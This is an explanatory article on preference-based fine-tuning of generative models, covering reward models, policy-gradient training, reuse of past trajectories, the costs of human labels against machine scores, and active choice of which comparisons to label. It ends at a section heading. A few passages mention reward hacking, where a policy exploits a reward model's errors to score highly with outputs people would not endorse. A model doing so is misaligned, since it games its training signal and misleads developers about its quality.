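# The cost of reward queries in preference-based fine-tuning of generative models, and the reuse of past trajectories

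## What is queried, and what can be reused, when a generative model is trained on preferences?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of language models and image generators, in which developers adjust a model according to judgements about which of its outputs are better. It follows pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus and an image generator learns to turn random noise into pictures like those in its training set. Pretraining alone does not teach a model to respond helpfully. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", continues with the same question about Germany and Italy instead of answering. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or an attractive picture, but most people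 can look at two answers and say which they prefer, and the method relies on that ability. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Later work builds on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied this approach to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and their three-step method became standard. Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

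### From human choices to a reward model

The recipe starts with imitation. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, then trained GPT-3 to reproduce them on roughly 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model is the starting *policy*. This term comes from reinforcement learning and here means the generative model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt.

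Next the policy produces several outputs for one prompt, and a person judges them. Each judgement of which of two outputs is better is one *label*. To collect labels faster, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yields 6 to 36 labels. These are less useful than the same number of separate labels, because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the network they were training overfitted within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch element prevented the overfitting and reduced computation, since the network then had to process each response only once.

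That network is the *reward model*: it takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a supervised model by removing the final layer, which produces the words, and training it to put out a number in their place. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

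Suppose output A scores 1.5 and output B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. This is why Ouyang and colleagues could shift all the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

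Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices likely. For each label the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the network's weights more than an expected one.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that all raters judge on one shared scale and treats their disagreement as noise. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, concede that this assumption is not reasonable when a dataset pools many raters, but use the model, as nearly everyone does. It predicts tolerably well. In the work of Ouyang and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers left out of the training data with 69.6% accuracy.

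### From a score to a better policy

In the last step the humans leave the room. Ouyang and colleagues used another 31,000 prompts here, with no labels attached: the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the policy so that high scores become more common. The goal is the score minus a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an output from the current policy π, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this step. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, in nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), and is zero when they are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from π₀. For a given β, the best possible policy multiplies each output's probability under π₀ by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses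 were equally likely under π₀ and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one gets 73% of their combined probability at β = 1, while at β = 0.1 the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on a limited set of outputs, and a policy that strays far from them can produce outputs that score highly but that no person would endorse (over-optimisation).

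How does an optimiser raise the expected score, when the score arrives only after the output is complete? It treats the output as a *trajectory*, a sequence of steps, each with a known probability. For a language model the steps are tokens, the word fragments that it writes one at a time. Each token has a probability given the prompt and the text so far, and the probability of the whole response is the product of these. The optimiser then follows the policy gradient:

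∇J = E[A · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

J is the expected score, aₜ is the step taken at time t, and sₜ is the policy's input at that time. A is the advantage, the amount by which the trajectory's score beats a baseline. Moving the parameters along the gradient of log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes that step more likely. The update therefore makes every step in a trajectory more likely if the trajectory scored above the baseline, and less likely if it scored below. The calculation uses only the reward model's score and doesn't differentiate through the model, so the score could also come from a person or a laboratory test.

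A common baseline is the average score of several outputs for the same prompt. If four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0, the mean is 0.8, and subtracting it gives advantages of −0.6, −0.4, −0.2 and +1.2. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, also divides the advantages by their standard deviation. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same loop for image-type models: sample a group of outputs, score each one, compare it with the group, and update the model.

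The same loop applies to image generators because they also work in steps. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. At each step, the network supplies the mean of a Gaussian distribution, and the sampler draws a slightly cleaner image from that distribution. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats the current noisy image as the state and the next image as the action. The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished image is scored. The Gaussian density has an exact formula, so log π(aₜ | sₜ) is easy to compute.

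Flow-matching models, a close relative, need an extra modification. They turn noise into an image by solving a deterministic differential equation. The starting noise determines the whole path, so no step has a probability for training to raise or lower. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) therefore replaces the deterministic equation with a stochastic one. According to *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026), this preserves the original flow's distribution of images at each time. The added randomness also lets the policy explore, without which it would have little to learn from.

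### Whose samples?

The E in the policy gradient is an average over trajectories from the *current* policy. Each update changes the policy slightly, so the trajectories in memory no longer come from it. For this reason, the simplest algorithm in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black et al., 2023) takes only one optimisation step per round of sampling, after which the samples cannot be reused. The second variant allows several steps because it corrects for the mismatch with importance weights, the ratio of a trajectory's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it.

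*On-policy* training uses samples from the current policy, and *off-policy* training uses samples from an earlier or different one. RLHF tends to be on-policy. Lambert notes that the usual policy-gradient algorithms use recent samples, whereas some older game-playing systems kept a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience that the trainer samples repeatedly.

People who collect preference data use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, explains that they mean outputs from the current family of models, as opposed to a public dataset of other models' answers. He thinks using such outputs matters a great deal for the final result, though he admits that the need for them is not well documented. By the strict definition, most labels are already off-policy early in the optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons came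 from supervised policies, and only some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a popular method that needs neither the reward model nor the sampling. It expresses the score in terms of the optimal policy for a given β: r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula subtracts the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, so that term cancels. This leaves a loss on the policy itself, −log σ of the difference between β log(π/π₀) for the chosen output and the same quantity for the rejected one. Training becomes classification on a fixed set of labelled pairs. The policy generates no outputs during training, so the method cannot gather information missing from that set.

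### Labels, scores and samples

A human label requires someone to read both outputs and choose between them, and according to Lambert, collecting such data at scale costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Scoring a finished output with a reward model takes one pass through a network. Generating a sample usually takes many passes, one per token for an ordinary language model and one per denoising step for an image.

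The numbers of samples, labels and scores do not rise and fall together. Having people compare one pair of outputs for each of 1,000 prompts requires 2,000 samples and 1,000 labels, but no scores. A round of policy optimisation on the same prompts, with eight outputs per prompt, requires 8,000 samples and 8,000 scores, but no labels. "Reward query" can mean a label or a score, so a claim that some method needs half as many queries is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

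Uehara and colleagues make a related distinction. When an accurate reward is available on demand, as with some scientific simulators, they are mainly concerned with computing time and memory. When the reward is unknown and must be measured, the number of measurements also matters. For that case, they describe a loop that uses real feedback only to refit a reward model and then trains the policy against the refitted model, so one measurement can inform many policy updates.

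Reuse also comes in several forms, and each saves something different.

Old preference labels can be reused to train a reward model even after the policy that generated the outputs has changed, because it remains true that a person preferred A to B. Overfitting limits this reuse, however, and Lambert describes a single pass over the data as the most common practice to avoid it.

The policy can train again on old trajectories, using their original scores. This is replay in the usual sense, and it needs the off-policy corrections mentioned above.

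The trainer can also rescore old trajectories. If new labels have changed the reward model, the scores in the buffer are out of date, and the trainer can recompute them from the stored outputs without generating new ones. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method for agents that learn from a teacher's preferences while they act, does this because its learned reward changes as the teacher answers more questions.

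| Operation | New labels | New scores | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a person compare one new pair | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Retrain the reward model on stored labels | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Update the policy on N fresh outputs | 0 | N | N |
| Replay N stored outputs with their old scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescore N stored outputs with a changed reward model, then train | 0 | N | 0 |
| Run DPO on stored pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

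The rows of zeros are not free. Each still requires the computation of gradients, which for a large model is a serious expense.

### What replay cannot add

A fixed, deterministic reward model always gives the same output the same score, so replaying a scored trajectory saves one generation and one scoring. The replay adds no information about people's preferences, because all of that information came from the preference labels.

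Fresh samples don't add information about people's preferences either, though this is less obvious. Swamy and colleagues invoke the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data cannot increase the information they carry about their source. The reward model is trained on the labels and then produces the scores, and each step can lose information about people but cannot add any. A fresh sample does provide information about the reward model, because it shows how the model scores a new output, and this may help the optimiser. Replaying an old sample with its old score does not provide this information.

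The argument holds only if both conditions are met. If the judge is a language model that samples its verdicts at random, asking twice and averaging gives a less noisy estimate of that judge's preference, though not of any person's. If the reward model has since been trained on new labels, rescoring an old output reflects what it learned from them. Showing an old pair to a second person also counts as collecting a new label, as one might expect when labellers agree only about 73% of the time.

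Swamy and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning ends at the same policy as fitting the preference labels directly. The proof assumes that the policy and the reward model can represent exactly the same set of functions and that optimisation is perfect. Under these assumptions, scoring new samples with an old reward model does not improve the final policy.

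Their experiments gave a different result. They trained small language models on a text-summarisation task with two versions of DPO, using the same starting model, human data and settings. The offline version used the human-labelled pairs. The online version drew 25 samples per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on those same labels, and paired the top sample with the bottom one. Each training pair therefore required 25 samples and 25 reward-model scores, but no new human input. The online version clearly won, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

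Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simple rule for judging from the labels. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that score well under some simple rule, whereas direct fitting has to search among all policies. Their supporting evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy selected the best of several outputs nearly as well as one the same size as the policy. They present this explanation as the hypothesis their tests did not refute, which seems appropriately cautious for results from one main task and one family of models.

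In one of those tests, Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts, with new samples and new scores from the same reward model, and the win rate barely changed. So, at least in this setting, the online version's advantage probably did not come simply from having more scored outputs.

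## What does a human label cost, and what does a reward-model score cost?

A human label costs from about 20 cents to about $30, depending mostly on who gives it. A score from an ordinary reward model costs a few thousandths of a cent, but one from a frontier language model that writes out its reasoning first can cost as much as a crowdworker's label. Training usually needs many more scores than labels, so which costs more in total depends on the quantities as well as the prices.

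### Paying people

According to Lambert, developers who buy preference labels from specialist vendors pay about $500,000 for a small contract, and the data arrives in weekly batches over roughly six weeks. The first weeks are spent on calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The data should be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week. If it isn't, the vendor still delivers the remaining batches, with labels on outputs from a model the buyer may no longer trust. Postponing is difficult because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, and data that doesn't fit the buyer's training pipeline often becomes outdated. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model.

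Lambert gives a range of $1 to more than $10 for a single human preference. Published figures for crowdworkers are mostly lower. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 67 cents, using Google Cloud's price for text classification. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports spending $720 on Amazon Mechanical Turk for 2,000 comparisons with two annotators each, or 18 cents a judgement. The most recent estimate, from *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), is $1.30 to $1.55 per human-labelled pair. It divides the $60,000 or more that an earlier team paid its crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples collected. That team published in 2022, so the estimate reflects wages from 2022 or earlier, and it covers only labour.

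Expert labels are harder to price. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work written by a language model, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. The team valued an hour at $125 for lawyers recruited through a data company and $1,000 for those at large firms, so a median comparison was worth about $4 or $32. The large firms' lawyers worked pro bono, so nobody paid the higher price. *ProMedical* (2026) also reports a price of $4 per comparison, for licensed physicians, but each comparison took about half an hour because the physicians also checked the answers against a detailed rubric, so they earned about $8 an hour. A quoted price for "expert labels" therefore means little without the task and the time it took.

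Labellers spend most of their time reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult query. Those who also marked the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, 9% more, and their work yielded about ten training pairs instead of one. Most of those pairs were synthetic, built from the passages people disliked. Images are quicker to compare. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts took a median of 21 to 28 seconds per pair of paintings.

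A usable pair also costs more than a single judgement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) had three to five people judge each pair, then discarded 10% of the pairs because the judgements were too far apart and another 22% because they averaged out to no preference. If each judgement cost $1.30, each remaining pair would cost roughly $5.60 to $9.30. *HPSv3* (2025) used 9 to 19 annotators per pair for its image dataset, and trained its reward model only on pairs on which they agreed with more than 95% confidence.

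### Labelling budgets and training budgets

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train that year's leading models. They compared the combined estimated revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the reported computing costs of models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.

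The two sides of this ratio don't match well. A labelling company's revenue includes work for customers who trained none of those models, and it covers all the data the company sells, such as written answers and expert-made problems as well as preference labels. The computing figure covers only the final training runs, not the research before them or the cost of building data centres. Both choices raise the ratio. Leaving out labelling by a developer's own staff, which appears in no vendor's revenue, would lower it, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of that labelling there is.

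One of Zhu and Kang's two case studies is MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model whose reinforcement learning used about 140,000 samples and cost about $500,000 in computing. At an assumed $100 per human-made sample, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. They point out that the data would still cost more than the computing if their assumed price were ten times too high. But $100 is the price of a carefully prepared problem with a checkable answer. At $1.30, the estimate for an ordinary comparison, 140,000 labels would cost $182,000, less than the computing. The 3.1 figure is decent evidence that human work of all kinds is a major expense for frontier models, but it doesn't show how much preference labels in particular cost.

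### Paying for a machine's judgement

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning that they return only a number, after a single pass over the finished response. Wang and colleagues estimate that producing a score takes about as much compute as generating one token. A judge that writes out its reasons before scoring can need to generate hundreds of tokens.

Scalar reward models are much faster than reasoning judges. *Think Twice* (2025) reports 0.015 seconds per judgement for a 7-billion-parameter scalar model, against 9.5 seconds for its own 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 10.3 seconds for a competing 32-billion-parameter one. The scalar model is more than 600 times faster than either. *RLBFF* (2025) estimates a smaller difference of about two orders of magnitude.

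Studies disagree on whether the extra time improves judgements. In *Think Twice*, the reasoning judge averaged 82.6% accuracy across the paper's benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model. Wang and colleagues found the opposite with their own data. Their best scalar model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while none of their models that gave a written choice between two responses scored above 90.0. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) likewise reports an 8-billion-parameter scalar model that beat every language-model judge it was compared with on all seven benchmarks. Training data seems to matter at least as much as written reasoning.

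The dollar cost of a score depends on the model and how much it writes. *SeekJudge* (2026) prices a small self-hosted model at $0.04 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written, and lists OpenAI's GPT-5-mini at $0.25 and $2.00. At the self-hosted rate, a scalar model costs $0.00004 to score a prompt and response totaling 1,000 tokens. GPT-5-mini costs about $0.0023, nearly 60 times as much, to read the same text and write 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

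Stronger judges cost far more. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $7.07 for 200 gradings, or 3.5 cents each. Setting it to reason harder raised that to 14 cents but didn't change its 84% agreement with the reference grades. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, more reasoning raised agreement from 72% to 84%. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates 36 cents per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, while crowdworkers cost that project 41 pence per example for three people's labels. Labelling sentiment is simpler than comparing long answers, but these figures show that a machine judgement isn't always cheaper than a human one.

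### Where the time goes in a training step

Scoring usually takes only a small part of a training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical times for one step with a 70-billion-parameter model: 30 to 45 seconds to generate the responses, 5 to 8 seconds to score them, 4 to 6 to compute their probabilities under the frozen starting policy, and 8 to 12 to update. Generation is about 60% of the step and scoring about 10%. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher share for generation, more than 68.4% of the time in a setup with a reward model.

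Many papers say that generation takes over 70% of training time. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the figure from earlier work to motivate reusing trajectories. Actual measurements from 2026 vary widely:

- *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 80.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 86.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. In an earlier stage of the same project, the shares were only 37% and 23%.
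- *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) reports 66% to 73% on mathematics and 56% on an office task in which the model uses tools.
- *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49% for a 32-billion-parameter model given response lengths from real user traffic, and 58% when the responses were lengthened to imitate long reasoning.

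Output length explains much of this spread, and the longest outputs matter most. Responses from the larger *CantoneseLLM v2* model averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time.

These shares limit how much time replay can save. Removing generation entirely would at best nearly halve the duration of a step if generation takes 49% of the time, but could make the step more than seven times faster if it takes 86.6%. Fresh samples are also getting faster to generate through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the policy checks them in a single pass. *Online Draft Co-Training* reports that this technique made mathematics training steps 1.13 to 2.02 times faster without reusing old trajectories.

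Scoring took almost no time in some of these runs, but that doesn't carry over to preference training. *CantoneseLLM v2* used a verifiable reward, which checks the answer automatically, and all the scoring in 150 steps took about 11 seconds. A language-model judge is slower. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) describes two runs that differed only in whether a judge was active. The judge lengthened the average step by 22.6%, from 110.5 to 135.5 seconds. Much of its work overlapped with other computation, or the increase would have been larger. In an offline version of the method, judging took 5 hours and 50 minutes out of about 8 hours.

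### Using people to correct a machine's labels

A developer might drop human labels if a machine can label a pair for a cent or less. Banerjee and colleagues tested this by spending equal sums on human-labelled and synthetic pairs. A synthetic pair cost them one to two cents, including the conversation, both responses and 32 votes from a judge model. Models trained on synthetic pairs came close to their best performance after a few hundred dollars. The same money bought only a few hundred human-labelled pairs, which did little to improve the models. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three base models beat their best results from synthetic data on helpfulness, but none did on summarisation.

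This comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels, however, because the synthetic pairs also came with newly generated responses, and each model learned to imitate the preferred responses before it learned from the preferences. Better responses could therefore explain part of the advantage. A language model also judged the results, though it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, by contrast, reports that automatic curation alone did not produce satisfactory results.

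In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had a language model label every pair and people correct the labels most likely to be wrong. To find those labels without checking them all, they trained a reward model on the language model's labels and then looked for the ones that didn't fit.

Suppose a machine labels A as better than B. If the reward model also scores A well above B, the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data and is probably right. If the two scores are close, or B scores higher, the label is suspect. Xu and colleagues sort all the pairs by this gap and find the two points where the resulting curve bends sharply. They treat pairs before the first bend as reliable and those after the second as doubtful. At the far end, where the reward model strongly prefers B, they reverse the label without asking a person. Human labelling starts just short of that region.

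A new reward model then learns from the corrected pairs and the more reliable machine labels, and the process repeats. The training set includes each corrected pair four times, so that the far more numerous machine labels don't outweigh them, and leaves out many of the machine-labelled pairs closest to the doubtful region. In one test on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, five rounds of corrections raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without these two adjustments, the same amount of human labelling raised it only to 75.8%.

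Xu and colleagues ran the process on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest. The human share came to 6% of the full Anthropic dataset of 161,000 pairs and 7% of a summarisation dataset of 93,000, or roughly 9,700 and 6,500 labels. They then trained a small language model on the resulting labels with DPO and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred its answers to those of the starting model:

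| Source of labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting human labels clearly worked better than assigning the same number at random. The claim that 6% to 7% of the labels can match full human labelling has weaker support, because the experiment collected no new human labels. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed every label it disagreed with (25% for conversations and 20% for summaries), and treated the result as the truth. Their simulated annotators answered from these corrected labels, which the reward model had already made consistent and which took every human label in the dataset to prepare. Real people would be less consistent,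 and probably slower too, since the method sends them the pairs that are hardest to judge.

### A worked budget

Suppose a project buys 20,000 human labels to train a reward model, then trains a policy on 640,000 scored responses (eight for each of 80,000 prompts). In this example, each prompt and each response is 500 tokens long, and the costs exclude gradient updates.

| Item | Assumed price | Total |
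|---|---|---|
| 20,000 labels | Crowdworkers, $0.18 | $3,600 |
| | Replication estimate, $1.30 | $26,000 |
| | Lawyers at large firms, $32 | $640,000 |
| 640,000 scores | Scalar model, $0.00004 | $26 |
| | GPT-5-mini writing 1,000 tokens, $0.00225 | $1,440 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, default, $0.035 | $22,600 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning, $0.143 | $91,600 |
| 640,000 generated responses | Small self-hosted model | $77 |

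With a scalar reward model, even the cheapest labels cost about 140 times as much as the scores. There are 32 scores for every label here, so scoring becomes the larger expense once a score costs more than 1/32 of a label, or about 4 cents for a $1.30 label. A Gemini score costs slightly less than that at the default setting and much more at the high setting. The Gemini prices come from grading mathematical proofs, so they may be high for ordinary conversation.

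Repeated runs lower the threshold. A developer comparing settings, for instance, can train ten policies with a reward model built from one set of labels, but each run needs its own scores. Scoring ten runs with Gemini at the default setting would cost $226,000, while the labels would still cost $26,000.

Comparing time gives a different result from comparing money. At the lawyers' median pace, 20,000 comparisons take 640 hours of work, and at 419 seconds each they take about 2,300 hours. The scalar model in *Think Twice* could score all 640,000 responses one after another in under three hours. The reasoning judge, at 9.5 seconds per response, would need about 1,700 hours, which is comparable to the human labeling time, although a developer can spread that work over many machines at short notice.

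If targeted labelling needed human labels for only 6% of the 20,000 pairs, those 1,200 labels would cost $1,560 at $1.30 each, about the same as GPT-5-mini scores for one run. Having GPT-5-mini label all 20,000 pairs would add less than $100. This estimate is optimistic because the 6% comes from a much larger dataset with simulated annotators, and a smaller pool of pairs may need a larger human share.

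## How many labels can be saved by choosing what to ask?

Choosing which outputs people judge cut the number of labels about fourfold in a study with real people and more than tenfold in one with a simulated person. In other experiments, it did no better than picking pairs at random. The benefit depends partly on what the labels are for, because the pairs most useful for training a reward model can be poor for training the policy. It also depends on whether a developer wants to reduce labelling or generation, since the tenfold saving required generating many outputs that the labeller never saw.

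### What makes a comparison informative

Xu and colleagues started from a fixed set of pairs and sent people the ones that a machine had probably mislabelled. A program that chooses its own training examples, an approach called active learning, can also choose which pairs to form.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that one comparison gives about a score gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the first output. This product is 0.25 for an even match, about 0.10 for a gap of 2, and under 0.02 for a gap of 4. Comparing a good answer with gibberish is therefore nearly useless for measuring the gap, because the outcome is almost certain in advance.

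An evenly matched pair isn't always worth asking about either. A reward model may predict 50% because many labels have shown that the two answers are equally good, in which case another label would be random and add little. It may also predict 50% because its training data contained nothing like them. An ensemble, which is several reward models trained on the same labels, can separate these cases. If all the models predict 50%, the variance of their predictions is zero. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label will favour one half over the other.

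### Sixteen responses for one label

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built a training loop around this kind of disagreement. Their policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that has already learned to imitate good answers, and their reward model starts from the same network. One round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, drawing every token from its five most likely choices.
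2. A set of 100 small networks, called heads, scores each response. The heads share the large network underneath, so the expensive part of the computation happens only once per response.
3. For each prompt, the program looks at all 120 possible pairs and works out 100 predictions of which response the labeller will choose. It sends the pair with the largest variance for a label.
4. The 64 labels update the reward model and the heads.
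5. The policy trains on its own responses, using the updated reward model's scores, and the next round begins.

Each head adds the output of a trainable network to that of a fixed random network. Where there are plenty of labels, the trainable part learns to cancel out the random part, so the heads agree. On unfamiliar responses, the random parts still differ, so the heads disagree. Together, the heads increase the model's size by less than 5%.

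The chosen pairs look sensible. For a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative, the pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on it would have been wasted.

The policy update uses a simple signal for each response Y, compared with another response Y′:

signal = p(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

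Suppose the reward model puts the probability at 0.8. If ε is zero, Y gets +0.3 and Y′ gets −0.3, so the update raises Y and lowers Y′ equally strongly. Online methods that train this way tend to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by making ε a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge. With ε = 0.02, the signals would be +0.32 and −0.28.

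They report that the nudge works but don't explain why. One plausible reason is that lowering a response's probability raises the probability of other text, some of it much worse, and a slight net push towards responses the policy writes counteracts this. Reducing the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint also dealt with the collapse, but both gave worse results.

### Where the tenfold saving comes from

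Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, with reward models and policies of about the same size:

| Algorithm | Who writes the labelled responses | Pair sent for a label | When the models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting policy | Random | After the last label |
| Periodic | Most recently retrained policy | Random | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 | Every 64 labels |
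| Information-directed | Current policy | Two of 16 with the largest variance | Every 64 labels |

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed algorithm matched the win rate that the offline algorithm reached with 200,000. Both win rates were measured against the starting policy on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. According to the team, earlier work on active selection had reported two- to fivefold savings in labels, on narrower sets of prompts.

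Only part of the tenfold saving comes from choosing which pair to label. The offline policy learns from two random responses per prompt. The online and information-directed policies also learn from the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, which is a much sharper contrast, and they use the nudge. Their labels are also for responses that the current policy writes.

Comparing the online algorithm with the information-directed one comes closest to isolating the effect of choosing which pair to label. The two differ only in that choice and in the design of their heads, and the more elaborate head design didn't help the other algorithms. The information-directed algorithm did better in this comparison too, but the tenfold figure doesn't measure that difference.

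The labels in these experiments came from a reward model rather than people. It was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the policy, and Google had trained it on real human choices. For each pair, the reward model computed a Bradley-Terry probability and sampled the choice from it, so the labels were realistically noisy. A model used in place of human labellers in this way is called a *gold reward model*.

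The same gold model judged the final win rates. Because it scores responses independently of the smaller reward model used in training, it can reveal a policy that exploits that model's errors. It can't reveal its own errors, so a policy that had learned to produce responses that Gemini scores highly but people dislike would count as a success. The simulated labeller also has one fixed set of preferences and follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the learned reward model assumes. Real labellers differ in their preferences, so the saving may be smaller with them.

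The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving at one million labels, is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the win rates of each algorithm:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)⁻ᵇ

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. Setting the two curves equal shows that the saving grows as n raised to the power b₁/b₂ − 1, where b₁ is the value of b for the information-directed algorithm and b₂ is the value for the offline one. For the saving to rise from a factor of 10 at 20,000 labels to a factor of 1,000 at one million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂. If it were 1.8 times b₂, the saving at one million labels would be a factor of about 230.

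The projection also requires offline training on a billion labels, whereas the experiments had 200,000 training prompts with one label each. Under the formula, both algorithms eventually reach a 100% win rate, but Asghari and colleagues cite research in which conventional methods gained very little from much more preference data. If either algorithm levels off early, the curve is no use for predicting results at a million labels. The tenfold result deserves to be taken seriously because it was measured, though the team deliberately left out details that others would need to reproduce it.

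### What the saving costs

Each round uses 64 labels and 1,024 responses to the labelled prompts. The policy then generates another 1,024 responses to 64 new prompts, and these responses are scored but not labelled. That makes 2,048 responses for 64 labels, or about 640,000 for 20,000 labels. Half of the responses need scoring twice, because the reward model changes between choosing the pairs and training the policy.

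The offline algorithm generates four responses per label, two for the label itself and two for training the policy, while the information-directed algorithm generates 32. But the offline algorithm needs ten times as many labels to reach the same win rate, so it generates about 800,000 responses in total. At that win rate, the information-directed algorithm uses fewer labels without generating more text, though it computes more scores, roughly 960,000 against 400,000.

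If a project can afford only 20,000 labels, offline training would require about 80,000 responses. The information-directed algorithm would get more out of the same labels but require eight times as many responses, or about 640,000. At the prices given earlier, generating and scoring those responses with small self-hosted models costs about $100, while 180,000 extra labels at $1.30 each would cost $234,000.

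The main inconvenience is probably the waiting. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and the labellers must finish each round before the policy can generate the next set of responses. A simulator labels each batch immediately, but with a vendor that delivers weekly, the 313 rounds would take about six years.

### Uncertain pairs and clear pairs

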